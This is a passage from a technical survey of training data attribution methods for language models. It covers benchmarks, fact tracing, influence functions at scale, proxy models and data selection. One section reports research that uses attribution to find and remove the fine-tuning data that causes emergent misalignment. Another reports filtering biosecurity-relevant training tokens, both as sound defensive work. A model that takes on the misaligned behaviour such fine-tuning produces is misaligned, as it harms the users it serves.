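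TRAK is missing from most of these comparisons. Bae and colleagues left it out of their GPT-2 test because no public implementation handled language modeling at the time, and Quirke and colleagues' table doesn't include it. Vary and colleagues ran TRAK on WikiText-2, with 2,048 dimensions and the sum of the log odds over all tokens as the output, but they show its LDS only in graphs. The most similar methods with scores given as numbers are LoGra and FactGraSS, which project gradients layer by layer. Both had an LDS of about 0.235 in Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 test. In the comparison with MAGIC on Gemma-2B, TRAK did no better than chance.

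### Finding the source of a fact

The fact-tracing benchmark that Park and colleagues used consists of short texts, each labeled with the facts it states, and questions about single facts. They fine-tuned mT5 to fill in hidden words in the texts and kept only the questions it answered correctly after fine-tuning but not before. For each of these questions, an attribution method ranks all the texts and is scored on how high it places those labeled with the relevant fact.

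The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. A question counts 1 if that text is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/10 if tenth. TracIn scored only 0.09. The table shows the other methods' scores alongside the results of the retraining test described at the start.

| Texts chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Drop in accuracy after removal |
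|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.77 | 10% |
| The benchmark's labels | 1 by definition | 12% |

Keyword search does well on the first measure because a text that states a fact about a person nearly always contains the person's name. The retraining test's result depends on what the model learned from a text, unlike BM25's ranking and the benchmark's labels. On that test, even the labels do hardly better than BM25.

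Several texts often state or imply the same fact, so a model can lose one source and still learn the fact from another. mT5 may also have stored some of the facts during pretraining without being able to produce them in response to the benchmark's questions. Fine-tuning would then have taught it how to answer the questions rather than the facts themselves. In that case, removing the labeled sources would do little damage, while removing texts with a similar sentence pattern could do a lot, even if they were about other people.

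That possibility also counts against reading the 34 percent as a success for fact tracing. A user who wants to know where a model learned that someone was born in Korea probably doesn't want a list of texts that taught it to complete sentences about birthplaces. Such texts might also support hundreds of other answers. Measuring accuracy on unrelated facts after the same removal would help separate the two effects. If that accuracy fell by a similar amount, TRAK would have found texts the model needs in general rather than the source of the particular fact.

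The benchmark can also penalize an attribution method for a correct answer if the labels miss some of the texts that state a fact and the method ranks those texts first. Quirke and colleagues' library includes a synthetic set of facts for models too large to retrain, which avoids gaps in the labels but still yields only retrieval scores.

### Models with billions of parameters

At larger sizes, even running an attribution method becomes difficult. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Computing a gradient for every pretraining passage would have taken about as much computation as the pretraining. To reduce this, they used a keyword filter to select candidate passages for some targets, and processed many targets together so they could reuse each training gradient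 across them.

The most influential passages for the largest models tended to be related to the target in meaning, while those for smaller models more often just shared words with it. A passage that mentions two phrases in the same order as the target can have a large estimated influence, but the estimate falls to nearly zero if the order is reversed. For example, a sentence that gives a man's name and then his office would do little to help the model produce the name from the office.

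Nobody could pretrain a 52-billion-parameter model again to test these estimates, so Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC on smaller models. They compared its estimates with the proximal Bregman response function rather than with retraining results. Influence functions are designed to approximate that function, so agreement with it shows that the computation works, but not that removing the passages would change a newly trained model. The keyword filter can also discard influential passages that share no words with the target.

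EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory. A common type of layer in these models turns d inputs into 4d outputs, so it has 4d² weights. EK-FAC stores two matrices for this layer, with d² and 16d² entries, which together is more than four times the number of weights. On one machine with eight A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues could run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and plain gradient products on models with up to 72 billion.

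LoGra's factored projection makes attribution at this size more practical. In its developers' tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion-token dataset, LoGra achieved up to 6,500 times the throughput of a more compute-intensive method and used a fifth of the memory. Much of this speedup presumably comes from storing the projected training gradients once and reusing them for every target, as TRAK does.

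TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, applies the same approach to more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text. It turns the loss gradient g of each text into a short vector in four steps.

1. Divide each entry of g by the square root of its running average squared size, which the optimizer Adam stores.
2. Project the result to a lower dimension.
3. Correct it with a matrix that estimates curvature from products of gradients, combining those of training texts and those of target texts.
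4. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the inner product of the two final vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Including target gradients in the third step reduces the weight of what all the targets share. If every target has the form "X was born in", the correction makes that wording count less and the name count more.

The fourth step keeps a few texts with very long gradients from ranking first for every target, but it also discards gradient length, which is relevant to the LDS. If two texts have gradients that point in the same direction but one gradient is five times as long, both texts get the same score, even though removing the text with the longer gradient changes the output five times as much, to a first approximation. This may be one reason for TrackStar's LDS of 0.184, although Quirke and colleagues mention only the compression.

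A low LDS on GPT-2 is thus compatible with TrackStar's good results on the 8-billion-parameter model, where its passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than BM25's did. Neither result predicts the other, because the tests differ in which texts they use and when they change the training data. The test on the larger model uses only the highest-ranked passages and adds a passage to a finished model, while the LDS counts all texts and removes half of them or fewer before training begins.

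Outsiders often can't apply the methods that did best on GPT-2 to larger models. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish the final parameters but not the intermediate ones, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only for their own fine-tuning runs. Most developers don't publish the pretraining data either, so outsiders can't score it with any method. Bae and colleagues add that gradients and curvature may change drastically during a large language model's pretraining. SOURCE might then need many more segments than the three used for GPT-2.

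*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) answers its question mostly in the negative. It reports poor results for influence functions in most of the fine-tuning tasks it examines, and suggests three causes:

- The approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate at this size.
- Fine-tuning may stop before the model has converged.
- A change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in the model's behavior.

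The GPT-2 results support the first two. SOURCE does not assume convergence and has a higher LDS than EK-FAC, and MAGIC, which avoids both problems, predicts the retrained losses almost perfectly. The results are harder to reconcile with the third, at least when the behavior being predicted is the loss on a text. That objection is stronger for behavior such as refusing a harmful request, because a model can become slightly less likely to refuse at every token without changing what it does.

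### Removing high-scoring text from larger models

Retraining hundreds of times is impractical for most models with billions of parameters, but researchers can sometimes do a few fine-tuning runs. Quirke and colleagues took this approach to check MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of which came from text related to that knowledge. The target was the model's average loss on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity.

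One experiment used MAGIC to score single tokens instead of whole texts. The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, so each token can have its own weight, and one backward pass through training gives the derivatives for all the weights. Retraining without the 10 percent of tokens that had helped most by MAGIC's estimate raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10 percent was removed.

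The larger effect is small in absolute terms, though the ratio of about 21 is impressive. A loss increase of 0.062 means the probability of a correct token falls by about 6 percent on average. Random tokens are also an easy baseline to beat, because much of the fine-tuning text contributes little to any particular set of questions. A list of biological terms would probably beat them too. The experiment shows that the scores contain information about the effects of training on these tokens, but not whether a simpler filter would have worked as well.

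Another application compares attribution with a specialized alternative. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. No reference answer exists whose loss could serve as the output. Quirke and colleagues' library therefore lets the user sample several answers to a prompt and have another language model rate how strongly each one shows the behavior. If rᵢ is the rating of answer yᵢ and r̄ is the average rating, the output is, up to a constant factor,

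f = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. With four answers rated 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. A training example gets a high score if it made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the others. The sampled answers and their ratings stay fixed during attribution, so the other model's judgment doesn't have to be differentiable.

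In 2025, Louis Jaburi and colleagues used this output to find and remove the training data behind emergent misalignment. According to Quirke and colleagues, the filtering reduced the behavior about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, and sometimes more. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random removal, because WildGuard is what a developer might otherwise use. Attribution requires a way to recognize the unwanted behavior, but no prior definition of harmful text. However, its scores depend on the ratings, so if a judge rewarded an irrelevant feature of the answers, attribution would identify the data behind that feature.

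Broader comparisons are less favorable to attribution methods. *DATE-LM*, which tests methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, found that no method was best on all tasks and that simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. The ranking also changed with evaluation details. A method's LDS on GPT-2 therefore poorly predicts how well it will filter a particular dataset. A developer would do better to include a keyword search or a classifier in any trial.

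### Where datamodels are missing

Few of these language comparisons include datamodels, and none of the GPT-2 tests do. The largest example here is Park and colleagues' 20,000 fine-tuning runs on QNLI. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fits datamodels to models fine-tuned on new facts. Bae and colleagues left even empirical influence out of their language experiments because of the compute it requires.

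For GPT-2, the compute required doesn't fully explain why datamodels are missing from the comparison. Vary and colleagues split WikiText-2 into 4,656 training passages and fine-tuned 8,000 models to measure the LDS. A datamodel for this task would have one weight per passage, so 8,000 runs would provide far more measurements per weight than on QNLI. The existing runs are poorly suited to the regression because they cover only 400 different subsets, but the same number of runs on 8,000 different subsets would allow a direct comparison of datamodels with EK-FAC, SOURCE and TRAK.

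Datamodels are harder to compute for fact tracing, where the benchmark has 1.56 million training texts. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues trained one network for every 43 training images and got datamodels with an LDS of only 0.1445. Even at that ratio, fact tracing would take about 36,000 fine-tuning runs of mT5. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues studied, a single additional pretraining run was too expensive, so computing a datamodel of its pretraining data is infeasible unless smaller models can be used instead.

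## Using small models to attribute the behavior of large ones

When a model takes too much compute to retrain, researchers often compute attribution scores on a smaller model, called a proxy model, and apply them to the larger one. Unlike a surrogate, a proxy is usually a real network trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can combine the two, for example by running TRAK on a proxy.

The approach assumes that a change in the training data moves the outputs of small and large models in the same direction. Write f_small(S) and f_large(S) for the average outputs on one target after training on S. If

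f_large(S) ≈ a + b · f_small(S), with b > 0

for every subset S, then scores that rank the small model's outputs correctly also rank the large model's. The small model can be much worse overall, because a absorbs a constant difference. But b is unknown, so the scores need rescaling before they can predict the size of an effect.

### How closely small and large models agree

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets. Six were existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. Automatic selection methods produced the other four, one of which consisted of the texts expected to hurt performance most. The researchers measured each model's loss on two collections of general text and on four tasks.

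Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. The 40-million-parameter model was 19 times smaller than the largest model and used 370 times less compute.

Across the ten training sets, the losses of 57-million-parameter proxies correlated highly with those of the largest models, even though the proxies used 175 times less compute. The paper's appendix gives 80 million parameters and a factor of 85 for the same comparison. The correlation was generally higher for larger proxies. At 40 million parameters, it remained high on four test sets but weakened on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, which has questions about a given passage.

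Most attribution problems involve smaller changes than replacing the whole training set. A model trained mainly on program documentation will probably predict ordinary prose badly at any size, and a few such extreme cases can produce a high correlation across ten points. The result therefore supports predictions about swapping data sources more strongly than predictions about removing a few texts.

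An experiment on CIFAR-10 comes closer to attribution. For each of four target images, Khaddaj and colleagues removed either up to 10 percent of the training images, chosen at random, by TRAK score or by resemblance to the target, or 25 to 75 percent of the target's class. They compared two versions of ResNet-18, one a quarter of the usual width and the other twice the usual width. The average margins of the two versions were close to linearly related for all four targets.

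### Agreement on average and on single examples

The losses of a small and a large model can be strongly correlated across training sets when averaged over a test set, even if they are weakly correlated on most individual examples. Suppose changing the training data shifts the loss on every example by the same amount in both models, and this shift has a variance of 1 across training sets. Each loss also has an independent component, specific to that example and model, with a variance of 9. The correlation between the two models' losses on a single example is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging over 1,000 examples reduces the variance of the specific component to 0.009, which raises the correlation to 0.99.

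The language models partly followed this pattern. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, the proxy's losses correlated highly with the large model's for most individual examples, but on SQuAD the correlation was lower for many examples. Some of the disagreement may be training noise, which averaging over examples also reduces.

To choose data that improves a benchmark score, it is enough for the small model's attributions to agree with the large model's on average, but explaining why the large model gave a particular answer requires the attributions for that answer to agree.

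### Scores from smaller networks

Khaddaj and colleagues then tested attribution scores directly by computing TRAK scores from ResNets of different widths and measuring how well these predicted the outputs of the widest network after retraining. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) ranged from 0.19 to 0.21, although the smallest network had about 240,000 parameters and the largest about 180 million. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest network.

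If the scores predict each network's own outputs equally well and their errors are independent, the drop from 0.21 to 0.19 implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the outputs of the smallest and largest networks. But both figures are low, so errors in TRAK could hide differences between the networks. The researchers acknowledge that a better attribution method might show a different tradeoff between size and accuracy.

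Proxy models reduce the total compute for attribution by less than they reduce the compute for training. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that, with 80 million training texts, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 3,900 times as much compute to train as one with 125 million. But computing and projecting the small model's gradients takes about 200 times as much compute as training it, and the compute for this step grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Using the small model therefore reduces total compute by a factor of about 82.

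### Choosing pretraining data with DsDm

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used small proxy models to choose pretraining data. Their candidates were 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens each from C4, a collection of web text. They computed TRAK scores from four 125-million-parameter language models, for targets drawn equally from SQuAD, trivia questions from the show *Jeopardy!*, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. They averaged each passage's scores over the targets and kept the passages predicted to lower the loss most.

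The researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected data and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on randomly selected data, using twice the compute. The table gives average accuracy in percent, calculated from the published results for each benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Random data, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random data, 1.8B |
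|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

Overall, DsDm matched the effect of doubling the compute. Almost all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble two of the three target tasks. Three benchmarks account for about three quarters of the gain.

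The other selection methods did no better than random data. SemDeDup, which removes passages with similar meanings, averaged 36.4 percent. A classifier that selects text resembling high-quality sources averaged 35.6 percent, and DSIR, which matches the frequencies of short word sequences, averaged 35.2 percent. Engstrom and colleagues also gave the classifier and DSIR the same three targets as DsDm, and neither beat random selection, so the choice of targets alone can't explain DsDm's advantage. Some of the passages that DsDm selected for single tasks looked like nonsense to a human reader.

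The proxies averaged only 31.8 percent on the benchmarks, so a weak model can supply useful scores for a stronger one. In this experiment, however, computing the scores took more compute than they saved. Based on the published settings, training the four proxies took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and computing gradients for all the candidates took roughly another 6.7 × 10²⁰. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2.0 × 10²⁰. The method can save compute overall for much larger models or when developers reuse the scores, as Engstrom and colleagues argue.

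Khaddaj and colleagues varied the size of the proxy model that DsDm used to select training data for a 760-million-parameter model, which they tested on SQuAD and LAMBADA. Proxies of every size, down to 125 million parameters, beat random selection. But the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's training compute. The image networks tolerated a much larger gap.

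### When outsiders cannot see the model

Someone outside the company that built a model may know its training data and general design but have no access to its parameters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* trained various proxy models on a target model's training data and computed TRAK scores from them. The table shows how well the scores predicted the outputs of retrained target models.

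| Target model | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.458 |
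| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 design with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 |

A proxy model's similarity in design to the target model matters more than its size. TinyResNet predicts ResNet-9's behavior twice as well as ResNet-18 does, with less than a hundredth of ResNet-18's parameters. ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 are both residual networks, so knowing only the broad type of a company's model may not be enough to build a good proxy. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a favorable case, because they changed only the width of their image networks and kept the rest of the design the same.

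Outsiders who can query the target model might train the proxy to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. Distillation made the proxy's outputs more similar to the target's, but it changed the LDS by at most 0.03 and sometimes lowered it. Two models can have different gradients even when they give the same answers.

Some proxies give informative scores even before they have trained on the data. TRAK scores from the original GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.182 for GPT-2 models fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.161 for scores from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on only the top-scoring 60 percent of the articles' passages gave similar results with either set of scores, and both beat random selection. Randomly initialized image networks also gave TRAK scores with an LDS above zero.

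### Compressing the large model into a proxy

A developer who has the large model's parameters can derive a proxy from it instead of training one separately. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called IProX, which replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner matrices. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but replacing its matrix with a 1,000 × 200 matrix and a 200 × 1,000 matrix reduces that to 400,000.

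The standard way to find the thinner matrices is singular value decomposition, which minimizes the squared error in the weights. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well at mild compression, but the ranking of gradient-based scores deteriorated much faster. Chen and colleagues instead minimize a weighted error:

‖S^½ (W − Ŵ) A^½‖²

where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. A contains the average products of the layer's inputs, and S contains those of the loss derivatives, as in K-FAC. Suppose a layer has two separate weights, 3 and 1, and the compressed version can keep only one. The standard method keeps the 3. If the typical input is 0.1 for the first weight and 2 for the second, and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs, the weighted values are 0.3 and 2, so IProX keeps the 1. A second stage trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and outputs.

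Chen and colleagues got better fine-tuning data for the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B by using a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter proxy than by using the separately trained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, their proxy cut the computation by more than half. Proxies hundreds of times smaller than the large model save far more. The method also preserves the large model's gradient-based scores, including any errors those scores make in predicting the effects of retraining.

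### Small training runs and the learning rate

Developers also use small models without attribution scores, by training one on each candidate dataset and choosing the dataset that gives the best result. These experiments test the same assumption that proxies rely on. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. Rankings from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for the largest models in about 80 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

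Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that such tests should tune the large model separately for each dataset, as developers do. They compared 23 datasets this way, using target models with up to 1 billion parameters. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models they tried.

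To explain this, Wang and colleagues consider a single training step with learning rate η. The change in the validation loss is approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the Hessian of the validation loss. Suppose g_val · g is 2 for dataset A and 1.5 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 30 for A and 5 for B.

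| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0185 | −0.0148 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.125 |

Raising the learning rate from low to high makes B better than A, because curvature undoes more of A's gain at the high rate. Wang and colleagues saw such a reversal between two versions of a web-text collection when they slightly raised the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model.

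At a low learning rate, the first term dominates. This term is the inner product of gradients that TracIn uses, and it depends mainly on how well the training data match the validation data. Wang and colleagues prove for a simple model that, with enough width and a small enough learning rate, two datasets rank in the same order as they do for infinitely wide models. For language models, they recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested only training that uses each text once, so the advice may not apply when data repeat.

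These experiments compare whole datasets. They do not test whether a low learning rate also makes a proxy's scores for individual texts more accurate, although a low rate should reduce the linearization error of gradient-based methods.

### When the small model lacks the ability

A proxy can't supply useful scores for a behavior it never shows. Suppose the output is 1 if a model writes a working program and 0 if it doesn't. If every small model fails regardless of its training data, the output is always 0, and a datamodel would give every training example a weight of zero, even if some of them enable a large model to succeed.

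Magnusson and colleagues found this pattern on several benchmarks. Accuracy on HellaSwag and two other tasks did not rank datasets usefully until the small models were trained with a certain amount of compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the largest models predicted the final ranking better than a trivial baseline.

A small model that does no better than chance on a benchmark may still be a useful proxy if we measure a continuous output instead of accuracy. By using the probability of the correct answer, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80 percent of comparisons on HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the losses of proxies that did no better than guessing on HellaSwag still correlated highly with the large model's.

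But a small model's loss can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability being studied. Even if the model can't solve a problem, training on some texts may make the correct answer more likely because the model learns the answer's format or common words. Attribution would then find those texts, while the large model's success might depend on texts from which it learned the solution. In the EK-FAC results, influential texts shifted from sharing words with the query to sharing its meaning as language models got larger, which may reflect a similar difference.
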